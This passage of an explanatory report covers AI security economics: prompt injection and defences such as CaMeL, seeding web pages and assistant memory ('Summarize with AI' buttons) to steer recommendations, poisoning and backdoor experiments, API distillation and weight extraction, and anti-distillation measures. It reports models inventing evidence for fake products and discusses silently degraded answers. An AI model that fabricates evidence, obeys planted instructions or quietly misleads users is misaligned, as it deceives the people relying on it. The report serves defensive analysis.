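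Narrow permissions are more dependable. A company could let one agent read customers' emails but not send anything, and let another send messages but not read any from strangers. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak included options to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations. Excluding those emails makes an assistant less useful, because it can't answer questions about them.

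CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to keep more of that usefulness. If Maria's agent used it, one model would see only her request and write a short program to find the week's invoices, extract the details and pay them. A second model, with no access to tools, would read the emails and fill in the names, amounts and account numbers. Nothing in an email could add a step to the program. The system would also track where each value came from, and check both the value and its source against a set of rules before using a tool. One rule might allow payments only to account numbers Maria had saved herself, which would stop a payment to the criminal even if the second model had copied his account number from the newsletter.

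*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL works with any model because the protection is outside the model. It also compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which restricts the network connections and files a program can use. A sandbox that allows email will allow an email containing stolen data, but CaMeL can block that email based on where its contents came from.

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving office work, banking and travel. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without any defence. That seems an acceptable drop for an agent that handles money. The drop could be larger for long jobs in which the agent has to change its plan because of what it reads, since CaMeL prevents such changes.

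The guarantees also depend on the rules. A new supplier normally sends its account number by email, so Maria would need either an exception to them, which a criminal could exploit, or a step where she confirms the payment, which she might do carelessly. CaMeL's programs use a restricted version of Python, a common programming language, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. CaMeL also doesn't stop an email from making the second model write a false summary, and Maria could lose money if she acted on it.

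### Why there are so few known thefts

Researchers have been demonstrating these attacks on well-known products for years, and Willison's list of successful ones goes back to April 2023. Criminals have had plenty of time to copy them, but confirmed thefts are still rare.

Until recently, there was little to steal through AI agents. Early chatbots could leak a conversation but couldn't pay anyone. Even in autumn 2026, only a small share of OpenAI's users used its agents, and many of those agents write code and have no access to a bank account. Older methods also still work. A criminal who can steal someone's password with a fake login page doesn't need to learn how to fool that person's agent.

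Researchers have also often found the flaws before criminals did. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the cases on his list, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. A demonstration has to work only once, but a criminal business needs an attack that keeps working long enough to recover the cost of developing it. That is difficult when a provider can change the model or its filters overnight.

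Some thefts have probably gone unrecognised. A victim of EchoLeak would have noticed a broken image at most. Maria's bank records would show a payment by a service she had authorised, and she might blame the supplier or her own mistake. Nobody could later connect the payment to the newsletter unless the agent's provider had kept a record of what the agent read. Unrecognised thefts probably don't explain most of the gap, though, because an attack on thousands of people at once would produce thousands of complaints about the same product.

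The low number of thefts is therefore weaker evidence about the next few years than about the recent past. Thieves will still face limits on cashing out, but more people are giving agents access to their money, and attackers are already planting malicious text for agents to read. Larger losses will probably appear first among cryptocurrency users and software developers, because thieves can keep stolen cryptocurrency and sell what they steal from developers.

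## Who profits from changing what a model says?

A seller can profit from someone's AI assistant without hijacking a payment. If he changes which product it recommends, the customer pays him willingly.

Suppose 100,000 people a month ask assistants which accounting program a small shop should buy, and the maker of a mediocre program gets it into 5% of the answers. If 2% of the people who see it buy it, the maker gets 100 extra sales. At a profit of $300 each, that is $30,000 a month, so the maker could spend several thousand dollars on fake reviews and still profit. A fraudulent investment platform could afford to spend much more, since one victim may hand over thousands of dollars.

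The 2% is the least certain number here, because there is little evidence on how much a steered answer changes what people do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) includes a pilot with 4,423 people. For some, a chatbot argued that social media benefits mental health whenever the subject came up, while the others got a balanced account. The slanted chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, a small effect, and the difference was close to zero nine weeks after it stopped. Shoppers are probably easier to influence, since they have asked for a recommendation and only need to follow it once.

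Agencies that get brands into AI assistants' answers have a safer profit than their clients. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes how they work in China. The agency asks several assistants a set of questions, publishes material about the client, and asks again. If the brand now appears, the agency has delivered what it sold, whether or not anyone buys the client's product. Many clients are new or lesser-known brands, or sell high-margin goods such as health products and cosmetics.

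### How this differs from search-engine spam

A high position in Google's results brings visitors, who bring advertising revenue, commissions or sales. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) puts the industry that helps websites rank higher at more than $80 billion a year. Part of that industry has always been spam. Google prohibits buying links to improve a site's ranking, stuffing forum comments with links, hiding white text on a white background and mass-producing near-identical pages. On 15 May 2026, it clarified that these rules also cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but it added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

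The comparison with search is imperfect. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) describes how AI answers give people information directly, so fewer of them visit the sources. A spammer who earns his money from advertisements on his own pages therefore gains little from being quoted. A manufacturer can still gain, because people may buy his product after reading the answer, even if they never visit his website.

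The seller may also need less of a reputation online. According to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), AI search relies less than ordinary search on popular websites and on educational and government institutions. A person reading ten search results can see that they come from different places, whereas a model merges its sources into one recommendation in its own words.

### Writing pages for a model to find

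When someone asks for a product recommendation, an assistant typically searches the web, reads several pages and writes an answer from them. Strangers can write on many of those pages. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) found that the top search result was a forum, blog or other user-written page for 52% of the products studied.

Luo and Chen saved real search results for 225 products and replaced the leading brand's name with an invented one in some of the pages. When they altered the top three pages, 12 models recommended the fake product in 13% to 74% of cases. When they altered only the first page, the two most vulnerable models recommended it in 27% of cases, but the same page had almost no effect lower in the results. The models sometimes made up supporting evidence, such as drop tests that a fake screen protector had supposedly passed.

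With three altered pages, the models recommended fake restaurants and other dining options 82% of the time, compared with 23% for fake phones and computers. Luo and Chen found that models recommended fakes less often in categories where they already recommended the same real brands as each other. An unknown supplement maker therefore has more to gain from fake reviews than an unknown phone maker.

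This experiment leaves out the hardest step, getting a fake page to rank in search, because each fake review inherited the search position of a genuine page. Zhang and colleagues avoided some of that difficulty by adding text to pages that already rank well. In one test, they added a sentence recommending a fictional Mexican restaurant to the search excerpt of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Across 11 topics, adding about 13 words to one page got an invented name into 22% to 37% of the reports written by three open-source research agents. Cryptocurrency was harder to promote than most other topics. The tests ran in a simulation, and the researchers did not attack OpenAI's or Google's research agents because that would have meant posting false information on the live web.

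Sellers can also rewrite their own product listings. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tested 1,152 listings containing text optimised to persuade the model that ranks them. The promoted item ranked in the top three in 57% of cases with the added text, compared with 17% of queries without it.

Results on the live web are more mixed. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that four AI search tools soon cited a concept that researchers had invented and posted about, but that posts on other topics mostly failed. An invented concept is an easy case, since no honest pages compete with it.

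Companies already manipulate what models say for commercial purposes. In March 2026, a Chinese television programme exposed agencies that used fake reviews to get popular assistants to recommend a smart band that did not exist, in some cases within hours. Koebler (2026) found in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that sellers of peptides, which people take as supplements, were flooding the Reddit forum biohackers for the same purpose. The forum's moderators eventually banned discussion of peptides, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. None of these accounts reveals how much the sellers earned.

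Anyone with an account can post a comment, so the main cost is the labour of writing plausible ones and replacing those that moderators delete. A comment works for as long as it stays online and search engines keep returning it, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long that is. Moderators can spot a campaign from the behaviour of the accounts, but a single comment is much harder to catch. Software that looks for unnatural text also does badly, because the planted text was more fluent than real users' writing.

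### Planting a preference in an assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts about their users and apply them in later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using this feature to promote themselves, usually through a button labelled "Summarize with AI".

A company can put a button on its web page that links to the reader's own assistant, with a request already filled in. The request is to summarise the page and then remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button. This is a form of prompt injection, but the instruction arrives as the user's own message, which models are trained to follow.

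Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted sources of health or financial advice, and the most aggressive ones contained instructions to save whole paragraphs of advertising copy.

These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone bought anything. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported attacks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. However, the number of companies involved is probably much higher than 31, because a search of email misses buttons that people click on websites.

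Free tools let any website owner add such a button, and one is advertised as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Each click affects only one person, whereas one forum comment can influence everybody who asks about the subject. But a saved preference can last until the user deletes it. The button is the easiest of these manipulations to detect, because the link contains the instruction. Microsoft advises companies to search their email for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

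### Placing documents in training data

A seller could also try to influence the model itself by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. The best-known experiment on this is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers.

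The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got more training data, up to 260 billion tokens in the main comparison. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this data. Each document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

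The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Researchers had previously assumed an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

This makes sabotage look easier than people had thought, but it doesn't show that a company could cheaply make a model recommend its products. The attack made the model produce gibberish, which nobody would pay for, and the trigger was a phrase that ordinary users would not type. A rare phrase also has no other meaning for the model to learn. A seller would want to change the model's answer to a common question, such as which car to buy, and the seller's 250 documents would have to compete with millions of genuine ones about cars.

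The models also had not gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data weakened a similar trigger, which made a model switch from English to German, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a planted behaviour can survive later training in models of up to 4 billion weights, though it also used a specific trigger.

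Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a form of poisoning closer to advertising. They first estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data. They found that 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 72% of those, and 5.5% of the remainder passed the quality filters. Overall, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so getting 250 documents into the training data would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting.

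They then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. This made the models more likely to favour the chosen company, but after later training on conversations, the larger models kept less than 15% of the effect and the smallest kept about 40%. Even at the lowest dose, the largest model would have been trained on about 520,000 tokens of promotion. That is some 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each, far more than 250. At a success rate of 0.13%, that many comments would take nearly 8 million attempts.

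An attacker who can tamper with the examples used for fine-tuning can change what a model says more directly. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) used poisoned examples to make a model insert advertisements for a fictional company, and the behavior passed to other models trained on its answers. But developers usually control fine-tuning examples closely, so the attacker would probably have to be an employee or contractor.

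Poisoning training data is a poor purchase for most advertisers, even though its effect would last as long as the model stays in use and ordinary tests of the model's ability would not reveal it. They might wait months for a new model, and could not check beforehand whether any of their text had got into its training data. An agency that promotes a brand on forums can show the client a changed answer from a model within days, and some of the same comments may enter future training data at no extra cost.

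### Where marketing becomes an attack

Marketers use the term "generative engine optimisation" for writing content to appear in AI answers. Much of this work is honest, such as publishing accurate prices and measurements in plain text. Wang Dingtao, an official at a Chinese industry association, told Beijing Youth Daily that lesser-known brands can't afford large advertising campaigns and rarely appear in AI answers without help. If models recommend only well-known brands, buyers may never hear of a better newcomer.

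Companies also have reason to correct false information. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test with an invented brand. Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot and two other services repeated claims from a fake article even though the brand's official page contradicted them. Ahrefs sells software to marketers, so it benefits if they worry about such misinformation. The test also suggests that a company could profit by publishing lies about a competitor.

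These arguments justify true statements from an identified seller, but not fake reviews or invented experts, which deceive the reader as well as the model. The "Summarize with AI" buttons go further and are an attack even when the company is respectable and its product is good, because they use the reader's assistant to carry out an instruction the reader never gave.

*SafeGEO* (2026) instead counts a rewritten page as an attack if the aim is to promote a product that is worse than the alternatives or fails one of the buyer's firm requirements. A tent maker who leaves out that his tent isn't waterproof could fall under this definition without writing anything false. The definition captures the harm to buyers well, but to enforce it, a provider would already have to know which product was best.

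### What would make manipulation less profitable

Luo and Chen tried four defences against their fake products:

| Defence | Fake recommendations | Genuine recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands | Rose by 10.5 percentage points | Not reported |
| Allowing only brands the model would name without searching | 95% removed | 68% lost |
| Allowing only brands that appear in at least 4 of 10 pages | 90% removed | 63% lost |
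| Putting professionally edited pages first and user-written ones last | 17% removed | None lost |

The two strict filters would hurt honest newcomers most. Reordering the pages does little harm but also little good. Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger version that removed user-written pages. This blocked their attack, and an automated quality score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They doubt that the score captures what readers lose, and for a question about restaurants, customers' comments may be the best evidence available.

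Better information about where a claim came from would let an assistant keep such comments without treating them as fact. The assistant could tell the user that a recommendation rests on one anonymous post from last week. Google already requires websites to mark paid links as sponsored, but a seller posing as a satisfied customer will not label his own posts. Google can also rank a manipulative website lower or remove it from its results, but this is little threat to someone who posts on Reddit under a false name.

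An assistant's memory is easier to protect. Microsoft lets Copilot users view and delete what the assistant has saved, but this helps only users who think to look. An assistant could instead refuse to save anything from a pre-filled link unless the user confirms it. Legitimate links rarely need to change what an assistant has saved, so this would inconvenience very few people.

Filtering training data works better against gibberish than against advertising. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the nonsense text, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change the trained model's beliefs survived because they read like ordinary opinions.

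## Why do competitors copy models through the API, and can they be stopped?

In a distillation attack, a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model without permission. These attacks are hard to stop because the copier behaves much like a good customer, asking sensible questions and often paying for the answers.

### How one model learns from another

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing bugs. It collects 100,000 real bugs from public code, each with a test that shows whether a fix works. It sends the bugs to a rival's model, known as the teacher, and saves each answer along with any reasoning trace. It then runs the tests and discards the answers that fail. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers and their reasoning traces one token at a time, much as a language model first learns from books and web pages. If this works,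 the student can also fix bugs that were not in the collection.

*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* describes a lawful version of this copying. The researchers put the same 1.89 million questions to three open-weight models, kept the answers they could verify, and trained a separate student model on each model's answers. The student trained on AM-Thinking-v1's answers consistently did best, even though all three learned from verified answers. A copier therefore has a reason to prefer one model over others as a teacher.

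Reasoning traces are especially useful for copying a model because they include the guesses and corrections behind an answer. A bug fix may change only two lines of code, while its trace can run to several pages. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of jailbreaking its API to get hidden traces for building R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. Google used to show customers Gemini's traces but then hid them, probably to prevent copying.

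A copier can still learn a lot from a model that hides its reasoning trace. *The Distillation Game* (2026) lists answers, sequences of tool use, corrections of errors and feedback on proposed solutions as material to learn from. A copier can also use reinforcement learning, where the teacher grades the student's attempts and the student is rewarded for high marks. The student can then improve without seeing the teacher's solution.

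Copying can save a lot of money. At $10 per million tokens, an exchange of 10,000 tokens costs 10 cents, so 16 million exchanges would cost $1.6 million. Rescorla estimated that a model's initial training costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The copier still has to pay for initial training, because a weak model can't learn much from a strong one. Copying mainly saves the later work of finding out which tasks and examples make a model good at coding or using tools.

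Copying can also put the public at risk. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites research showing that copied models often lose the safety training of the originals. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic gives the example of Zhipu, a Chinese developer it accuses of copying American models' hacking abilities. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, identifies the resulting model as GLM-5.3. Criminals already discuss GLM models, along with other open-weight models, on their forums.

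### Recovering actual weights

Distillation imitates the teacher model's behaviour without revealing its weights. An API can also leak weights, but so far researchers have recovered only a small part of a commercial language model this way. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack to do so.

To choose the next token, a language model first computes a list of *h* numbers that represents the text so far. Its final layer multiplies this list by a grid of weights, *W*, to produce a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. Typically *h* is a few thousand, while *l* can be 100,000. Each set of scores therefore contains *l* numbers but depends on only *h*. Someone who collects more than *h* complete sets will find that every further set is a combination of earlier ones. In a test on Pythia, an open-weight model, this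 happened after 2,048 sets, the model's true value of *h*. The same scores also reveal *W*, apart from a mathematical ambiguity they can't resolve.

For less than $20, the researchers recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also found the *h* of the more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and estimated that recovering its full final layer would cost under $2,000. For comparison, the open-weight model LLaMA 7B has an *h* of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its final layer contains about 131 million of its 7 billion weights, or roughly 2%. Methods for copying deeper layers had worked only on much smaller and simpler networks.

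The attack relied on APIs that returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers adjust tokens' scores. OpenAI approved the test on its models, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The companies could restrict those features and still sell their models' answers, but distillation has no similarly simple fix because it uses the answers themselves.

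### The campaigns Anthropic traced

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Data attached to requests led to particular researchers |
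| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer operation and vision | The same kind of data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request data, infrastructure and the company's public release plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer. The result resembles a reasoning trace and can serve as training data, although Claude may have originally reached the answer in a different way. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

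The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but if each account was active for 30 days, it sent about 22 requests a day. A programmer with a coding agent can send more than that in an hour, since each use of a tool requires another request. A limit low enough to stop these accounts would therefore stop many honest customers first. It might not stop the copiers at all, because if a provider allowed each account only 335 exchanges in total, they could open 48,000 accounts and get the same number of exchanges.

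Usage per account varied. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, which is still only about 38 a day over three months.

The three companies bought their access from resellers such as transfer stations. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another.

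A provider has to compare accounts to find a copying campaign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. Comparing accounts is less reliable for detecting small campaigns, because firms that test models also send thousands of similar questions.

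Anthropic published its conclusions without the records behind them, so outsiders can't check who sent the requests. It also has an interest in those conclusions, because it is a competitor and cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. But it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services, which makes a simple mistake less likely.

### What the American agencies allege

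The White House made a similar accusation in April. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The government promised to fight back, but Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that its plan would frighten China's AI laboratories.

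In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a much more detailed joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names the three companies Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). The agencies allege that the six companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

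The advisory lists the American models that each company used and the skills it wanted to copy. For example, the agencies accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also allege that MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was a MiniMax product. When a provider blocked one route to its models, some copiers' software automatically switched to another.

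These claims are specific, but a list of models doesn't show how much any Chinese model improved by copying them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns, and infer that it knew about them. The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, but they give no independent estimate of the full cost.

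Some of the details look wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of its models that DeepSeek released that year, but then the dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI offers to anyone, so Moonshot could have run it without an account. These problems don't show that the main accusation is false, but they do suggest that readers should be careful about relying on the individual entries.

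China rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that an embassy spokesman called the claims a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

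### How much of the progress comes from copying?

The published figures give good reasons to doubt that distillation explains most of the progress, a question that Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, treats as complex. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a tenth of the 1.89 million questions in the lawful experiment. They might have improved particular skills, but they could not have supplied most of what DeepSeek's models know. The agencies allege that DeepSeek also copied other American models, but do not say how many exchanges each involved.

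A small set of good examples late in training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so copying billions of tokens can matter even though developers use trillions in a large model's initial training. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, all aimed at coding and tool use, could plausibly have shaped how its model works as an agent.

Copying also doesn't limit the student to the teacher's level, although ABC News quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* cites evidence that students have matched their teachers and occasionally surpassed them. A student can learn from several teachers and then improve through reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check.

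The best way to settle the question would be to train the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without it. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result.

### How Anthropic tried to protect Claude's reasoning

In October 2026, Anthropic announced new defences that focus on reasoning traces. Its API already returned only a summary of the reasoning, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) showed that hidden reasoning could be recovered from commercial APIs and was about five times as long as the summary.

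Claude's full reasoning reaches the customer's computer in an encrypted block. The customer's program sends the block back with each new message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that copiers could edit the part of the conversation that precedes the block to make Claude decrypt its reasoning and print it. The API now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are the same ones that produced the block. If they aren't, the API returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, removes the reasoning and lets Claude answer without it.

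On several of the newest models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. A copier who has saved thousands of conversations can therefore no longer move them to a new account after Anthropic closes the old one.

This causes some trouble for honest developers whose programs edit a conversation to shorten it, add a reminder or change the available tools. They have to find other ways to do these things. Removing the reasoning is an easy temporary fix, but Anthropic warns that it can make Claude use significantly more output tokens, which the developer pays for.

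The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and three of the 5.5 models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation from them. But copiers can avoid the check on those four models by using a stolen key to an older account, which gives them another reason to buy stolen keys.

许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* describes the other defences, including a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language or write it inside particular tags. Systems like this often use a quick first check to select suspicious requests for a more careful second check. This classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

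Even at that rate, many of the blocked requests could be innocent. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a copier and the classifier catches every one. In a million requests, it would block 1,000 from copiers and up to 999 from honest customers. The innocent share would be much lower if copiers sent more of the traffic.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. The sooner an account is banned, the less a copier gets from it. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $5 to set up. That adds less than a cent to the cost of each exchange if the account lasts for 670 exchanges, but 25 cents if Anthropic closes it after 20. With model charges of 10 cents per exchange, the total for 16 million exchanges would rise from about $1.7 million to $5.6 million. A large company could still afford that, but it would need 800,000 accounts, and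 finding enough phone numbers and payment cards may be harder than finding the money.

Anthropic sets stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests blocked by its most accurate safeguards, those with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Blocked requests used to be free, so a copier could keep trying new wordings without paying. The charge won't deter someone using a stolen key, because the key's owner pays it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic can also charge honest customers for requests it blocks by mistake.

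### What the results show

Anthropic tested how much its hidden reasoning would help a competitor copy its model. It trained one student model on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of those traces. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects, the student trained on full traces solved 80.4% and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%.

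Hiding the traces therefore has a real effect, since the second student failed on 141 faults and the first on only 98. Whether the second student's score of 71.8% counts as good protection depends on how well it did before it learned from Claude. If it started at 70%, it learned very little from the summaries. If it started at 40%, it improved almost four-fifths as much with the summaries as the first student did with the full traces. Students may also have seen some of the faults before, because the faults and their repairs are public. That would raise both scores, so the difference between them is more informative than either score.

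The second result comes from actual attacks, where Anthropic reports early evidence that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more precise description, a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The range is wide, since a 90% fall leaves distillers with ten times as much data as a 99% fall.

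Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and the most skilled copiers are probably the hardest to detect. Suppose the copiers it detects used to take 10 billion tokens and now take 500 million, a fall of 95%. If undetected copiers took 2 billion both before and after, the true fall would be from 12 billion to 2.5 billion, or 79%.

The measure also covers only reasoning. A copier can still collect finished programs and records of tool use, which are what MiniMax mainly wanted. Even after a large reduction, the remaining exchanges may be enough for some purposes. If the number fell by 99%, from 16 million to 160,000, it would still be roughly what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

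A large fall in tokens may not reduce the student's ability by as much. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that simple attacks on a defended model can appear to fail when researchers test the student straight after distillation, then succeed once the student has had reinforcement learning. This may be because even poor copies of the teacher's reasoning give the student a useful starting point, which reinforcement learning then improves. Any serious competitor would do this further training anyway, so a test that leaves it out can make a defence look better than it is.

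Copiers can also switch to a less protected model, so Anthropic, which turned away paying customers to achieve these results, urges other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences. Some of the copying that stopped at Anthropic may already have moved to another provider, but nobody has published figures for all providers together.

### Giving suspected copiers worse answers

The American agencies recommend another approach, in which providers subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers. According to SecureWorld, a provider could make the model reason less deeply, show a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary its style. The provider would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators but not the account holder, since a copier who knew could switch to another account. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, adds that the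 advice applies to requests the provider is highly confident are malicious.

Researchers have tried several ways of making traces hard to learn from. One of the first, Antidistillation Sampling, works as the teacher generates a trace. It estimates which tokens would help a stand-in student learn, and makes the teacher less likely to choose them when other tokens would also make sense. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead rewrites the trace, which reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. Stronger students lost more accuracy, apparently because they learned the faulty reasoning better.

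These methods also tend to make the reasoning traces worse for people, such as a programmer who reads them to check a repair. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a model can keep giving correct final answers while its reasoning becomes much less useful, so a test that checks only answers will miss the damage. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that traces often read less naturally as they become harder to learn from.

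Odd-looking traces are also easier for a copier to notice and discard. *Hiding in Plain Sight* shows that two well-known methods leave visible flaws in the text. A copier could instead have another model clean up the traces. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changed the style of solutions to school mathematics problems and found that the changes still harmed the student model after DIPPER, an older paraphrasing program, had reworded the solutions. A company that builds language models has much better rewriting tools than DIPPER.

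*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a defence may work against one kind of attacker and fail against another, so researchers who don't specify the attacker can overestimate it. The attackers here are well equipped. The agencies report that Chinese companies try to detect countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect. Such a company could send the same questions through several accounts and compare the results. It also knows what to look for because the agencies have published their advice.

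An honest customer is much less likely to notice that the provider has silently given a worse answer, and may conclude that the model is bad at the task or use a faulty program without knowing it. The Next Web similarly objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers. When a provider wrongly blocks a request instead, the customer sees an error and can complain, so the provider learns of its mistake. A provider that silently gives worse answers would lose those complaints, which could have shown it how often it mistakes honest customers for copiers.

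Providers can reduce what copiers gain without hiding that they are doing so. When Claude Fable's classifiers flag a request as distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told, according to an announcement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. The essay criticizes the announcement for leaving out other safeguards described in Fable's system card, which target work on developing advanced language models. Telling users helps copiers somewhat, but they could probably detect the switch anyway by testing the answers.

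A watermark would harm honest customers less, though it would only help detect copying, not undo it. The provider slightly changes its model's text in ways that a student model picks up during training, then queries a suspected student to look for those changes. In the experiments on rewritten traces, a few queries were enough to detect the watermark, with almost no false alarms. If watermarks survive a competitor's later training, they could provide the public evidence that the accusations against Chinese companies have so far lacked, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can query.

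## Who would steal the weights, and what would stop them?

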